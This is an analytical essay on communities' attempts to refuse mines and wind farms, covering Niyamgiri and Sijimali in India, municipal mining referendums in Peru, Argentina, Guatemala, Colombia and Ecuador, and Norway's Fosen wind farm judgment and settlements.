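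Vedanta said the mine would bring jobs and development to one of India's poorest districts, according to a BBC report that London Mining Network (2013) reproduces. The area was poor, and the state had told the Supreme Court that local people, including the tribes, lacked proper housing, hospitals and schools. Some residents wanted the mine, and after the ministry's decision a pro-mining group called a shutdown in Lanjigarh in protest. Seen this way, a few hundred people, some in hamlets with 16 voters, had blocked a project that could have benefited many thousands. Naresh Chandra, a Vedanta director, told shareholders that the Forest Rights Act conferred "a right to consultation, not to veto".

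Defenders of the result can reply that the assemblies had to decide whether the mine would violate their rights, not whether it was good for Odisha, and that a small village's rights can be violated as easily as a large one's. Santosh Sarangi, the state's own tribal welfare secretary, reasoned this way. According to Mines and Communities, he told reporters that one village's refusal would have the same effect as twelve. By his principle, the complaint about numbers also matters less, because adding more villages could not have cancelled a refusal.

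The mine's wider benefit was also smaller than it looked. Vedanta's official said there were 991 million tonnes of bauxite within 60 kilometres of the refinery. If the company had expanded the refinery as planned, Niyamgiri would have supplied it for at most four years. These figures are persuasive because they come from the side that wanted the mine.

The weakness of this reply is that people live on the other hills too. If every village above a deposit could refuse, Odisha might lose an industry, and the state would have to weigh that loss against the rights of all those villages. The Niyamgiri votes did not raise this problem, since the villagers refused only for their own hills and Vedanta was free to look elsewhere. A community that refused superintelligence could not protect itself in the same way if others went on to build it.

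### Sijimali and the attempt to reopen Niyamgiri

Vedanta did look elsewhere. In 2023 it won the rights to Sijimali, a hill in the same two districts with about four times as much bauxite. Hindustan Times' *Vedanta gets key clearance for Sijimali mine access road in Odisha* (2026) reports that the lease affects 18 villages. On 7 April 2026, clashes over a 3.4-kilometre access road injured 70 people, 58 of them police. In Hemant Kumar Rout's *Hill in conflict* (2026), villagers describe a police raid at three in the morning, while the police say they used tear gas against a violent crowd and deny opening fire. The state argued that the road was public infrastructure and not part of the mine. The road received final forest clearance in May, subject to two cases before an environmental tribunal.

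In September 2026 Vedanta's chairman, Anil Agarwal, asked Odisha's chief minister to reopen Niyamgiri. Agarwal promised thousands of jobs and said the government had assured him it would help with the permits. He also claimed that new gram sabhas across the hills had unanimously approved mining. Lada Sikaka, president of the Niyamgiri Surakhya Samiti, which led the original resistance, told National Herald that this was "a blatant lie". An allied politician says that allegations of forged signatures reached the High Court, where Rayagada's district magistrate vouched for the meetings and said he had attended them. His testimony is much weaker evidence than the 2013 minutes, because he belongs to the administration that organised the meetings. An outside judge would make either side's account easier to believe.

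Police arrested Sikaka in October, along with Randall Sequeira, a doctor who works with tribal communities. They allege that Sequeira took part in violence against members of the public (Hindustan Times, *Odisha tribals protest doctor’s arrest; police allege anti-mining violence role*, 2026). Hundreds of people marched for the release of both on 26 October. At Sijimali, according to Akankhya Rout's *‘Sole earning member’* (2026), opponents of the mine face at least 40 police cases, five of which cover about 1,000 people, named or unnamed. Some of the accused may have committed violence, but cases on this scale could deter innocent people from speaking at an assembly, which would make any agreement reached there less free.

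The 2013 judgment doesn't limit how often a company can apply. A permanent ban on applying again would be hard to justify, because a people may change its mind. But the villagers have to refuse every time, whereas a single yes would allow the company to remove the hilltop for good.

The Supreme Court has strengthened the position of villages that refuse. On 18 November 2026 it struck down the acquisition of about 274 hectares for a Dalmia Cement mine in Sundargarh, another district of Odisha. Under a 2013 land law, the state needs the gram sabha's consent before it takes land in areas with special constitutional protection for tribes. The two gram sabhas affected had refused in January 2020, but the state went ahead. The High Court had treated consent as advisory, but the Supreme Court found that there was "not even paper consent", according to Down To Earth's *‘Not even paper consent’* (2026).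 The court also rejected the company's argument that a gram sabha could not override individual landowners who agreed to sell. The villagers waited almost seven years for a court to enforce their refusal, and the state may restart the acquisition if it follows the law.

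## Mining referendums in Latin America and the courts that overrode them

At Niyamgiri, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to ask the villages. Towns in Latin America had no such order, so some organised their own votes. They used the popular consultation (*consulta popular*), a local or national vote on a public question. In a town consultation, every adult resident may vote, whatever their ancestry. The result shows what the town's voters want, which is different from the consent of an Indigenous people.

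Disputes usually began when a national ministry granted a mining concession and local people heard about it afterwards. Town councils could not cancel a concession, but they could plan land use and consult residents on local affairs, and some used those powers to hold a vote on the mine.

### Tambogrande and Esquel

Tambogrande, a district in northern Peru that grows mangoes, limes and rice, held one of the first of these votes. Bowlsby and Busnel (2017) recount in *Referendum on Mining in Tambogrande (Piura, Peru)* that residents learned from a press release in May 1999 that Manhattan Minerals, a Canadian company, had concessions there. The mine would probably have displaced more than half of the town's 16,000 people, according to The Northern Miner's *Locals shoot down Tambo Grande plan*. Protesters burned the company's offices and wrecked the model homes it had built for the families it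 planned to move. In March 2001 an assassin killed Godofredo García Baca, one of the opposition's leaders. The municipality then withdrew its approval of the project and called a vote. The Washington Times reported that the national government withdrew its sponsorship of the vote, delaying it by several months.

On 2 June 2002 residents of Tambogrande, Peru, voted on whether they agreed with mining in the district's urban and farming areas and in the land set aside for their expansion. Of 36,937 eligible voters, 27,015 (73%) took part. Nearly 94% of them voted against and 2% in favour, and the rest cast blank or spoiled ballots. Newspapers that reported about 99% against were counting only valid ballots. The central government declared the ballot illegal and offered public hearings on an environmental study instead, according to Down To Earth's *People's verdict ignored* (2002). Residents,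 who could have spoken at the hearings but not voted, refused to take part.

Manhattan maintained that the vote did not legally affect its concession, although it promised not to proceed without popular consent, according to a report carried by Mines and Communities. The project ended before Manhattan had to keep that promise, when the state mining company, Centromin, announced in December 2003 that Manhattan had not met the financial conditions of its contract.

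The ore is still in the ground. In September 2023 ProInversión, Peru's investment promotion agency, announced El Algarrobo, a new project to mine one of the same deposits, and later that year awarded it to the Peruvian mining company Buenaventura. Factor Tierra's *Why Did Tambogrande Invoke the Local Referendum 22 Years Later?* (2024) reports that residents pressed their local authorities to take a position on the 2002 result, and that all of them came out against mining. It also mentions illegal and informal mining in the north of the district, which the vote could not stop.

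On 23 March 2003, residents of Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, voted on a gold mine planned by Meridian Gold. Turnout was 75%, and 81% voted against the mine, according to a Freie Universität Berlin overview of such votes (2018), which lists the result as legally binding under Chubut's constitution. Within weeks the province banned open-pit metal mining and the use of cyanide. Argentina's provinces own their minerals, so the politicians who had to face Esquel's voters also had the power to stop the mine. In December 2021 the provincial legislature passed a law opening part of Chubut to mining, but repealed it within a week because of mass protests.

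### Sipacapa

Sipacapa is a mountain municipality of about 16,000 people in western Guatemala, roughly three-quarters of them Indigenous. In November 2003 the energy ministry gave Montana Exploradora, a subsidiary of the Canadian company Glamis Gold, a 25-year licence for the Marlin gold and silver mine, which lies partly in Sipacapa and partly in a neighbouring municipality. Convention 169 had been in force in Guatemala since 1996, but the state had not consulted the Maya communities. The mine had $45 million in World Bank finance, according to Pueblo Maya Sipakapense's *Denuncia ante la Comisión Interamericana de Derechos Humanos* (2007), the communities' petition to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The Commission examines complaints before they can reach the Inter-American Court.

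The municipal council called a vote for 18 June 2005 on whether residents were for or against open-pit metal mining. Five days before the vote, the company persuaded a judge to suspend it. The council complied on 17 June, but learned the same day that the Constitutional Court had declined to order a suspension in a parallel case brought by a lawyer. The village authorities decided that the higher court's decision took precedence and went ahead with the vote. The petition also accuses the company of paying children to hand out leaflets saying the vote had been called off.

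Each of the thirteen communities voted separately, by show of hands, on large sheets of paper or with ballots. Of the 2,564 people who took part, 2,448 voted against mining and 35 in favour. Eleven communities rejected it, one supported it and one abstained. The petition does not give turnout as a share of the electorate. The participants were about a sixth of the population, counting children, which is rather few to speak for the whole municipality. The petitioners answer that the municipal government won office with only 1,200 votes.

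Article 27 of the council's rules declared the result binding within the municipality, but the Constitutional Court struck the article down on 8 May 2007. According to COPAE's *Constitutional Court's resolution ratifies the legitimacy of the community consultation* (2007), a summary by a Catholic pastoral commission, the judges relied on article 125 of the constitution, which declares the exploitation of minerals a public necessity. But they upheld the vote itself as a legitimate way for people to express themselves, and urged Congress to regulate the consultation of Indigenous peoples.

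The Corte de Constitucionalidad explained its reasoning more fully in *Expedientes Acumulados 1643-2005 y 1654-2005* (2008), its judgment on the company's own lawsuit. Montana had argued that only the national electoral tribunal could call a vote, that the council was disposing of state property, and that it was reducing the sovereignty of the state. The judges rejected all three arguments. They held that the tribunal's role concerns the national votes that the constitution regulates, and that a council may ask its residents about matters of local interest. Asking them does not transfer minerals to anyone. It also does not reduce sovereignty, even when the decision belongs to another authority, because residents who answer are exercising their rights of free expression and petition. For the same reason, their answer does not bind that authority, so the ministry could lawfully ignore the vote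 in Sipacapa, although the council had been entitled to hold it.

The Marlin mine ran from 2005 to 2017 (CNCA, *Case Study*, 2023). In May 2010 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asked Guatemala to suspend the mine while the Commission considered the petition, and the government announced it would comply. But in 2011 the Commission withdrew that request and asked only for measures to protect the communities' water (Legal Cultures of the Subsoil, *IACHR petition and precautionary measures regarding Marlin Mine authorization and Mayan communities*). In 2020 the company was still working on drinking-water projects for the communities, and in September 2021 a member of Congress was still questioning officials about whether the state had complied.

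According to Oxfam, other Indigenous communities in Guatemala have organised votes since 2005 because the state had not consulted them about mines and dams. Indigenous Planet reports that they regard such votes as an ancestral practice tied to their right to decide what happens in their territories.

### Cajamarca

In central Colombia, the South African company AngloGold Ashanti had spent more than a decade exploring the La Colosa gold deposit near the town of Cajamarca. Reuters' *Colombia municipality, home of AngloGold project, votes to ban mining* (2017) put the potential investment at $2 billion and the yield at 28 million ounces.

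Cajamarca's mayor would not call a vote on mining, so a citizens' committee did. Colombia's electoral registry, the Registraduría (2023), records that the committee applied on 19 February 2016. It collected the required signatures, and the town council approved the vote by ten to one, according to Sur's *Queremos agua. Queremos vivir*. AngloGold then challenged the wording in court, and the Consejo de Estado (2016), the country's highest administrative court, found the proposed question unconstitutional. The question that reached the ballot, reproduced in Pachakuti's *Cajamarca, Tolima*, asked whether voters agreed to mining projects and activities in the municipality.

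Cajamarca voted on 26 March 2017. Flores da Cunha (2017) reports 6,165 votes against the mine and 76 in favour, with 16,312 people eligible. Turnout was about 38%, just above the third of the electorate that Colombian law required. Supporters of the mine had a good reason to stay at home, because voting Yes would have helped the referendum reach that threshold. The 76 votes in favour are therefore a poor estimate of how many people wanted the mine. The 6,165 votes against are much better evidence of opposition, because opponents had to turn out for the result to count.

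Before the result, AngloGold had said it would continue with the project. Afterwards it said it respected citizen participation but complained that the debate had been badly framed. *¡El agua vale más que el oro!*, a profile by Mexico's national university (UNAM), lists the project as cancelled and dates its suspension to 27 April 2017.

### The Colombian judgment of 2018

Cajamarca's vote was one of a series. Sur's *En el contexto del triunfo de Pijao y Arbeláez* (2017) lists seven Colombian municipalities that voted between July 2013 and July 2017, each with more than 96% against. One was Cumaral, where 97.4% voted on 4 June 2017 to reject oil exploration and production. The oil company Mansarovar Energy challenged the local tribunal that had approved the question, and the case reached the Constitutional Court.

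The Corte Constitucional issued judgment SU-095 on 11 October 2018. The court's own summary, *Comunicado No. 40* (2018), gives the following argument.

1. The state owns the subsoil and the non-renewable resources in it. Whoever extracts them pays royalties, which benefit the whole nation.
2. A municipality may hold a popular consultation only on matters within its own powers. Land use is one of those powers, but the real purpose of the Cumaral question was to ban extraction from the subsoil, which is the state's business.
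3. A local vote therefore cannot prohibit extraction in a municipality.
4. The municipality still regulates land use, and citizens have a right to take part in decisions that affect them. National and local authorities must therefore coordinate their decisions.
5. Colombia had no adequate procedure for doing this, so Congress should create one as soon as possible.

The court gave Congress thirteen criteria for the new procedure. Several resemble the consent standard, requiring that information be prior, clear and sufficient, that the parties act in good faith, and that participants be legitimate and representative. But another is that local authorities have no veto, so the procedure would be more or less free, prior and informed without requiring consent.

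The judges used their power to order the mining and oil agencies to improve their dealings with municipalities, but they only urged Congress to legislate. The towns therefore lost their strongest instrument immediately, and its replacement depended on Congress.

Justice Alberto Rojas Ríos dissented. He thought the company should have lost at the outset because it had taken no part in the proceedings it was complaining about. He also objected that the people of Cumaral had already voted, so the court was undoing a completed act of participation. Finally, he argued that a popular consultation did not confer a veto, because its result took effect through measures the municipality then adopted, which any court could review. The majority could have left the votes alone and struck down any measure that went too far.

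Lower courts and litigants soon relied on SU-095. In the town of San Bernardo, a claimant cited it in asking the Consejo de Estado (2018) to stop a vote due ten days after the ruling. In 2019 the Constitutional Court struck down article 33 of a 1994 law, which had required a popular vote whenever a mining project threatened to change a municipality's land use. The Consejo de Estado has described SU-095 as a drastic change from earlier cases, which had been expanding local autonomy.

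### Ecuador

In Ecuador, as in Colombia, the state owns underground resources. But Ecuador's constitution lets citizens call for a popular consultation on any subject and makes the result binding, with the Constitutional Court checking the question in advance. So state ownership of minerals does not by itself rule out a local vote. Colombia's judges ruled out such votes by combining state ownership with a narrow view of what a municipality may ask.

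Ecuador held its first binding local vote on mining on 24 March 2019 in Girón, a rural canton in the south. About 87% voted against mining in the high wetlands of Kimsakocha, which supply the area's water. The Constitutional Court did not stop that vote, but later that year it rejected a proposal for a similar one across the province of Azuay. In September 2020 the court approved five questions for Cuenca, the provincial capital, about banning large and medium-scale metal mining around the sources of the city's rivers. On 7 February 2021 about 80% of voters supported the bans.

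The court had ruled that the Cuenca result would apply only to the future, so companies kept the concessions they already held. Dundee Precious Metals kept Loma Larga, a gold project in Kimsakocha, and in June 2025 the government gave it an environmental licence. The government revoked the licence in October, after tens of thousands of people marched through Cuenca in September.

The largest vote was a national referendum in Ecuador on whether to leave oil in the ground under part of Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon. Campaigners collected hundreds of thousands of signatures for it in 2013 and 2014, but the electoral authorities rejected so many that the proposal failed, and the state oil company began pumping in 2016. The Constitutional Court did not allow the question until May 2023. On 20 August 2023, about 59% of voters chose to leave the oil in the ground.

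The court had given the state a year to withdraw. The government closed the first well in August 2024, as the year ran out, and proposed a timetable running to 2029. By August 2025 it had closed ten of 247 wells. The referendum had come ten years late, and by then a refusal meant dismantling an industry that funded part of the national budget.

### Residents and peoples

The voters of Tambogrande, Esquel and Cajamarca acted as residents of their municipalities. Their claim was democratic, and neither Convention 169 nor the UN Declaration supported it. In Colombia, the Constitutional Court requires an Indigenous people's consent to a mine in some extreme cases, but it has denied towns a veto, so a farming town facing the same mine can at most expect to be heard.

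Sipacapa's council based its vote on both Convention 169 and the municipal code, and invited both the Maya population and every resident over eighteen. Article 27 called the outcome the sovereign decision of "the indigenous and non-indigenous population". Montana used this combination against the council in court, arguing that the convention never mentions voting and that a referendum of all residents disregarded the rights of the Indigenous ones.

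This argument has some merit, although the state had granted the company's licence without consulting the communities. Under the consent standard, a people decides through its own institutions, and outsiders could in principle outvote it in a mixed ballot. There was little danger of that in Sipacapa, where the vote took place village by village under the communities' own authorities and only 35 people supported the mine.

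The mixture probably did more harm by letting the judges treat the vote as a municipal opinion poll, so they did not have to decide how much legal weight a refusal by the Sipakapense people carried. COPAE made the stronger claim that the state had broken its own duty by granting licences without first consulting the Indigenous population, though it accepted that the vote could not prohibit mining. Even that claim would not have produced a veto in Guatemala. In a 2018 case about the Escobal silver mine, the Constitutional Court held that the Indigenous right to consultation is consultative and not binding, according to Legal Cultures of the Subsoil's *2005-2008 Constitutional Challenges to Community Consultation Processes brought by Montana Exploradora*.

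The Yasuní referendum raised the problem more sharply, because the Tagaeri and Taromenane, two peoples who avoid contact with outsiders, live in and around the park and could not vote. The electorate happened to decide in their favour, and in a judgment published in March 2025 the Inter-American Court told Ecuador to carry out the result. If 59% had voted for drilling instead, that majority would not have overridden the two peoples' rights.

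A national vote on superintelligence would resemble Cajamarca's vote more than the consent process the Saramaka were entitled to. It would have democratic authority, but its legal force would depend on the country's constitution.

### The town against the nation

The towns argue that the people who would bear the harm should decide whether to accept it. This argument is most persuasive in Tambogrande, where the mine threatened people's houses and a river that irrigated more than $100 million worth of fruit. Supporters add that a ballot is a peaceful way to settle a conflict. Researchers who asked Colombia's court to annul SU-095 warned that restricting the votes could lead to new violence and endanger the country's peace agreements, according to Colectivo de Abogados (2018). Tambogrande's history fits their view, since the arson and the murder came before the vote.

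Governments reply that everyone should have a say over a resource that everyone owns. If Cumaral refuses drilling, the rest of Colombia loses the royalties without having had a vote. Montana made the same argument to the Guatemalan judges, denying that any group, Indigenous or not, could veto development policies that affect the whole country. The strength of this argument depends on how much the country gains. The Sipakapense petition, citing a campaign documentary, put the Guatemalan state's share of Marlin's earnings at about 1%. If the true figure was close to that, the national interest was a weak reason to overrule the people who lived there.

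State ownership of the minerals also settles less than the courts suggest, because an open pit can reach the gold only by removing the farmland on top. The Colombian court recognised this when it called for coordinated decisions, but a party that cannot refuse is only being consulted.

Colombia held no national vote on La Colosa, and Guatemala held none on Marlin, so there was no national majority to set against the local one. The courts put a ministry's decision above a town's. An elected government does represent the nation, but that is a weaker basis for overriding a local vote than a national vote would be.

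In the Yasuní referendum, the country voted to stop drilling, but most voters in Orellana, the province where much of the oil lies, wanted to continue. The principle that those who bear the harm should decide is not much help here. People in Orellana live with the pollution, but they also hold the jobs and would suffer most from the closure, while the isolated peoples have the most to lose from drilling. Anyone who supports the results in both Cajamarca and Yasuní needs some further rule. One possible rule, inferred from these cases and not adopted by any court, is that either the locality or the nation may refuse a mine. Fewer mines would then open, and those blocked would include some that most people at both levels could have lived with.

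### Why some mines stayed stopped

The law explains only part of what happened. It clearly explains the outcome in Esquel, where the province turned the vote on the mine into a statute. Peru's government never recognised the Tambogrande vote, but Manhattan still lost the project. The official reason was that the company lacked money, though a 94% vote against the mine is unlikely to have helped it raise any.

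SU-095 removed the legal basis for votes like Cajamarca's, yet AngloGold did not build the La Colosa mine. A writer for Sur doubted that the company had held back out of respect for the vote. He pointed to its shareholders and to another deposit it was developing in the department of Antioquia. That is plausible, but the vote could still have mattered, because a company choosing between two deposits has reason to avoid the one where 6,165 people voted against mining.

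As at Niyamgiri, nobody had yet built the mine in any of these three places. The company still needed permits, investors or some local goodwill, and withholding any one of them was enough to stop the mine. At Marlin, the licence, the loan and the construction all came before the vote, so Montana could carry on.

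## Fosen: a wind farm found unlawful after it was built

Reindeer herders on the Fosen peninsula, on the coast of central Norway, had much more success than the voters of Sipacapa. In October 2021, an eleven-judge panel of Norway's Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the licences for two wind farms, Roan and Storheia, violated the herders' rights. The turbines were already running by then and are still running five years later.

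The herders belong to the South Sami, a branch of the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. South Sami have used Roan and Storheia as winter pasture since before the sixteenth century, according to *Rapport fra Norconsult om Fosenreinen forteller om mulige konsekvenser og interessekonflikt* (Vogt and Alnes, 2026). Two groups herd on the peninsula today, a northern one whose land includes Roan and a southern one whose land includes Storheia. Each group has three families, who may together keep up to 1,050 reindeer.

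### From the licences to the judgment

Most of the dates below come from the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2021-1975-S* (2021). Vogt and Alnes give the date construction began, and the Saami Council's *Confound by Norway’s disrespect of CERD’s request in the Fosen case* gives the dates of the UN request and Norway's answer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 June 2010 | Norway's energy regulator licenses Roan, Storheia and two other wind farms. The northern group appeals against Roan and the southern group against Storheia. |
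| 26 August 2013 | The energy ministry upholds the licences but removes part of the Roan site. |
| 25 August 2014 | The developer, Fosen Vind, asks a court to set the herders' compensation. |
| June 2016 | Construction begins. |
| 15 August 2017 | The district court finds that Storheia does not violate the herders' right to their culture. |
| 28 June 2018 | The district court awards about 8.9 million kroner to the southern group and 10.7 million to the northern group. |
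| 10 December 2018 | The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination asks Norway to suspend work at Storheia. Norway refuses on 21 December. |
| 2019 | Roan starts operating, with 71 turbines. |
| 2020 | The Court of Appeal also finds no violation but raises the compensation to about 44.6 million kroner for each group. Storheia is complete, with 80 turbines. |
| 11 October 2021 | The Supreme Court holds that both licences are invalid. |

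The company, Fosen Vind, brought the lawsuit to have the courts decide how much compensation it owed the herders for taking over grazing land. The southern group of herders therefore had to raise its refusal as an objection within a compensation case, arguing that the licence was unlawful and so there was nothing to value.

The state let the company take possession of the land and start building before the court cases were over. When the district court ruled against the southern group in 2017, the group appealed at once, but the higher courts rejected its appeal because the ruling could not be challenged until the district court had set the compensation. Both wind farms were finished by the time the Supreme Court considered whether they were lawful.

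The UN committee had asked Norway to stop work at Storheia until the Norwegian courts had settled the case, but it could not enforce the request. The ministry concluded that there was "no basis for stopping" construction (Karagiannopoulos, 2018, *Norway to build wind farm despite UN calls to suspend project*).

### What counts as denying a culture

The herders relied on article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the two general treaties that guarantee self-determination. Under article 27, states must not deny members of minorities the right to enjoy their own culture together with other members of their group. The article does not mention consent or land. But according to the Norwegian Human Rights Institution's *About the wind farms on Fosen and the Supreme Court judgment*, the Covenant applies directly in Norway and prevails over conflicting legislation.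 A licence that breaches article 27 is therefore void.

The state argued that the article protects only individuals, so a herding group could not invoke it. The Court accepted that the right belongs in principle to individuals, but it let the groups sue on their members' behalf because herders practise their culture together and each group holds its grazing rights collectively.

The harder question was how severe the damage had to be. Fosen Vind argued that "denied" meant an intrusion equal to total denial. The Court based its test on four decisions by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant. The committee had found no violation in three complaints about quarrying and logging on Sami land in Finland. In *Poma Poma v. Peru* (2009), it found a violation after a state measure had killed thousands of livestock and driven a woman from her land. The Court concluded that the test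 is whether an interference has a substantive negative impact on people's ability to enjoy their culture. Judges must also consider the effects of other projects, past and planned, much as the Inter-American Court required in the Saramaka case.

The facts came mainly from the Court of Appeal, which sat for 13 days, inspected both sites and heard ten expert witnesses. From January until around Easter, the reindeer live on lichen, which is easiest to reach on high ridges where the wind clears the snow. The turbines stand along those ridges. The Court of Appeal found that reindeer would avoid the wind farms, that Storheia and the eastern part of Roan were in practice lost as late winter pasture, and that other land could not fully replace them.

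Without remedies, the herds would have to shrink dramatically, by up to half on the herders' estimate. Leif Arne Jåma, who leads the southern group, made a profit of just under 300,000 kroner in 2018, so a much smaller herd might not have been worth keeping. If one family gave up, the other two would struggle to gather and slaughter the animals. The Supreme Court added that the South Sami culture is particularly vulnerable and that herding sustains both the culture and its language. It concluded that the wind farms would have a substantive negative effect on the herders' culture, though they did not deny it to them completely.

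The herders had taken part in the planning. Colman, Eftestøl and colleagues, the consultants who studied the project's effects on reindeer, thanked several of them by name, including Jåma. The Supreme Court recognised the close dialogue, but held that consultation cannot prevent a violation if the consequences are serious enough. This ruling is better for Indigenous peoples than the one in the Sara case, where the same court had counted participation in the state's favour.

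The herders won because of the damage, not because they had refused. Under article 27, a people that refuses a project can still lose if a court thinks the harm is too small. The consent standard starts from the people's decision, so the two standards protect different things, although they overlap when the harm is severe.

### Winter feeding and the green transition

The Court of Appeal had also thought that the wind farms threatened the existence of herding on Fosen. It allowed them only because the company could pay for the herders to feed their reindeer in winter. Under this plan, roughly half of each herd would have spent about 90 days a year in a small fenced area.

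The Supreme Court accepted that remedies can in principle keep a project within the law but rejected this one as too uncertain. Nobody had tried such a system in Norway, and the judges had no information about its effects or the animals' welfare. Keeping reindeer in enclosures is also very different from traditional nomadic herding, so the remedy might have damaged the culture it was meant to save. The herders would have needed the ministry's approval for permanent fences, and nobody had worked out how the plan would affect the legal limit on herd size, which depends on available pasture.

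Fosen Vind and the state also cited the green transition. The Court agreed that renewable energy was crucial, but held that article 27 does not let a state weigh a minority's culture against the general interests of society. Other articles of the Covenant, such as the one on freedom of movement, expressly allow limits. The Court reasoned that the protection would be ineffective if a majority could restrict a minority's rights whenever it had a legitimate need.

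The judges allowed for climate policy. If article 27 conflicted with another basic right, which might include the right to a healthy environment, a court would have to balance the two. There was no such conflict at Fosen because, as far as the Court could tell, Norway could have built its wind power somewhere less harmful to the herders. The regulator had considered several wind projects in the region in 2009 and chosen Roan and Storheia despite repeated warnings about reindeer, partly because their planning was further advanced.

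### Why the turbines stayed up

The Court did not order anyone to stop or remove a turbine. The herders had asked it to rule the compensation case inadmissible, and it did. It also ordered the company and the grid operator to pay the herders' legal costs, about 6.2 million kroner in total. As a result of the ruling, the herders lost the 44.6 million kroner that the Court of Appeal had awarded to each group, because a court cannot set compensation for land that nobody was entitled to take.

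On the day of the judgment, the herders' lawyers said that the 151 turbines could be torn down, according to The Guardian's *Norway* (2021). The decision fell to the energy ministry, which had granted the invalid licences. In December 2021 it announced that it would reconsider them but let the wind farms keep running in the meantime. In 2022 the government told the Sami Parliament that it aimed to keep both wind power and reindeer herding on Fosen, though it had not yet found a lawful way to do so.

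On 23 February 2023, 500 days after the judgment, young Sami activists occupied the energy ministry. Environmental campaigners, including Greta Thunberg, joined them in blocking the entrances to government buildings in Oslo. In March the government apologised to the herders for the human rights violation, and in April it started mediation. The timing suggests that the protests prompted the government to act when the judgment alone had not. They also brought the herders more public attention. In *Fem år siden Fosen-dommen* (Dunfjeld-Mølnvik and Eira, 2026), Jåma says that only two photographers came to the Supreme Court.

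### The agreements

The southern group settled with Fosen Vind in December 2023. The northern group settled in March 2024 with Roan Vind, which had taken over the Roan farm. Both agreements have the same main terms.

- The herders consent to the wind farm operating until its licence expires.
- The company pays the group seven million kroner a year. Hjort, the law firm that acted for Fosen Vind, says the southern group's money covers the disadvantages to herding and measures to support Sami culture.
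- The state tries to find extra winter pasture outside the district, ready for use in the winter of 2026–27.
- The company cannot apply to renew the licence without the herders' consent.

The payments at Roan run until 2043, according to *Agreement on an amicable settlement in Nord-Fosen*, published by Aneo, the energy company that owns Roan Vind. The northern group also asked the state to help set up a South Sami cultural fund, and the government promised to propose a grant of five million kroner.

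The ministry then dropped its review of the licences. The minister, Terje Aasland, explained why in a letter, *Avtale mellom Sør-Fosen sijte og Fosen Vind DA* (Olje- og energidepartementet, 2023). He argued that a state can repair a violation of article 27 through an agreement between the parties, combined with its own measures. He gave particular weight to the southern group's consent and concluded that the wind farm no longer violated the herders' rights.

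Consent came after the breach and repaired it, so it was not prior. Whether it was free is less clear. The government had said that it would return to reviewing the Roan licence if mediation failed, so the northern group had an alternative. But the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway Sami reindeer herders reach partial agreement over Fosen wind farm* reports that the group was still demanding the demolition of more than 40 turbines after the southern deal. It settled within three months. In the Ministry of Energy's *Agreement between Sør-Fosen Sijte and Fosen Vind* (2023), Jåma welcomed the end of "a long and unpredictable situation", and the company's chief executive called the process "demanding and exhausting". Exhaustion is a poor reason to accept a wind farm, but the herders were entitled to decide that they had fought long enough.

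The right to refuse renewal is much closer to the consent standard, and the ministry called it a "veto" in its press release, the word that governments had feared in 2007. The right can be used at the end of the licence, when the turbines will be old and the company will have had its income. A refusal will then cost far less than it would have in 2023, so everyone is probably more likely to respect it.

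### The pasture that has not arrived

The extra pasture was the part of the agreements the herders needed most, because the violation was the loss of winter grazing. According to the energy ministry's *Anbefalt tilleggsareal for vinterbeite for reindrifta på Fosen* (Energidepartementet, 2024), researchers studied twelve areas and judged one, Håmmålsfjellet–Sålekinna, clearly the best. It is in a different county, Innlandet. The government's instructions, published on its website, Regjeringen, had ruled out land within the existing Sami herding area.

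The search therefore moved the dispute to people who had no part in the agreements. Norconsult, the consultancy that assessed the area, found that it was suitable for winter grazing but that using it could cause serious conflicts with landowners and neighbouring herders and harm the habitat of wild reindeer. In a July statement, residents of Narbuvoll (2026) asked why the state needed so much land there when the area lost on Fosen was a fraction of the size. Their question is reasonable, but area is a poor measure of how much lichen reindeer can reach in winter.

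In *Høring* (2026), the agriculture ministry (Landbruks- og matdepartementet) invited comments on the plan until 26 October 2026 and said the government would then decide whether to proceed. Both agreements had intended the pasture to be ready for this winter, so they are unlikely to be met on time. The herders are still waiting for the land that was supposed to make up for the turbines, which the companies have kept.

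Meanwhile the state grid company, Statnett, wants to build a new power line across the southern group's land. In a February 2026 letter, the energy ministry quotes a report in which the group describes an "ongoing collapse" of herding on Fosen and warns that the line could cause a new human rights violation (Energidepartementet, 2026). The group has an interest in opposing the line, but its account is hard to reconcile with Aasland's hope in 2023 that the agreement would secure herding for new generations.

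Dunfjeld-Mølnvik and Eira visited Jåma for the fifth anniversary of the judgment, which was also his sixtieth birthday. He has nine years of schooling and has spent much of the past few decades in meetings, explaining the basics of reindeer to each new set of officials. He compared the uncertainty to walking with a nail in his foot. His niece Ingke, born the year of the first wind measurements on Fosen, expects to take over from him.

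### The case for building first

The state and the companies had better reasons for proceeding than the outcome suggests. When the UN committee asked for a pause in December 2018, the only court that had ruled on article 27 had sided with the state. The Court of Appeal also sided with the state in 2020, though with some doubt. The regulator and the ministry had spent years on the licences and made changes to protect the reindeer. A developer in 2016 could reasonably have expected to win in court.

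Fosen Vind also disputed the damage, arguing that summer pasture, not winter pasture, limits how many reindeer the district can support, that herding had always depended on subsidies, and that the herders could carry on with fewer animals. Fosen Vind's *The Fosen development and reindeer husbandry* notes that the company's three wind farms cover about 60 square kilometres of a district of more than 4,300, and that roads and installations directly affect at most 3% of that area. These figures understate the harm, because the turbines stand on the ridges the reindeer need most. The company's other objections failed largely for lack of evidence.

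The strongest argument for building first is that waiting for the courts can take years, though this goes beyond what the parties told the Supreme Court. The Fosen lawsuit took seven years to reach the court's judgment. If every objection halted construction for that long, people with weak claims could stop projects as easily as people with strong ones, and a country trying to replace fossil fuels would lose time it may need.

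This is a good argument against stopping every disputed project, but it doesn't justify what happened at Fosen. The courts could have decided the article 27 question before they calculated compensation. The southern group asked them to do this in 2017, more than two years before Storheia was complete. Waiting for that ruling would still have delayed the project, but probably for much less than seven years.

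### How sunk costs weaken a refusal

Rejecting Roan and Storheia in 2009 would have meant choosing other sites from the regulator's list, but by 2021 it meant dismantling working turbines. The two farms had cost about six billion kroner, according to Opinio Juris' *Wind Farms in Indigenous Areas* (2021). Enforcing the law in full had become far more expensive, although the law was no weaker.

Sunk costs do not always hurt the person who can refuse. A landowner with the power to order the removal of a finished building can demand a very high price, because the builder has so much to lose. The herders lacked that power. They had a judgment that the licences were invalid, while the decision about the turbines belonged to a government that wanted to keep them and that owned Statkraft, one of the companies behind Fosen Vind. The herders could threaten the companies only as far as they could persuade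 the ministry to act. (This account of the bargaining is an inference from the sequence of events. Neither the Court nor the parties put it this way.)

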